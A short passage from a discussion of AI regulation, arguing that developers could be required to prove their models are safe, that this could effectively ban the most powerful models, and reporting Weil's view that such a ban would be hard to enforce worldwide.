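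However, a regulator doesn't need to know how to build a safe model if the developer has to show that its model is safe. The regulator only has to judge the evidence, which is easier, though still hard when the developer understands the model much better than the regulator does. If no developer can yet produce convincing evidence, the requirement amounts to a ban on the most powerful models. Weil thinks a ban would be extraordinarily difficult to enforce worldwide.
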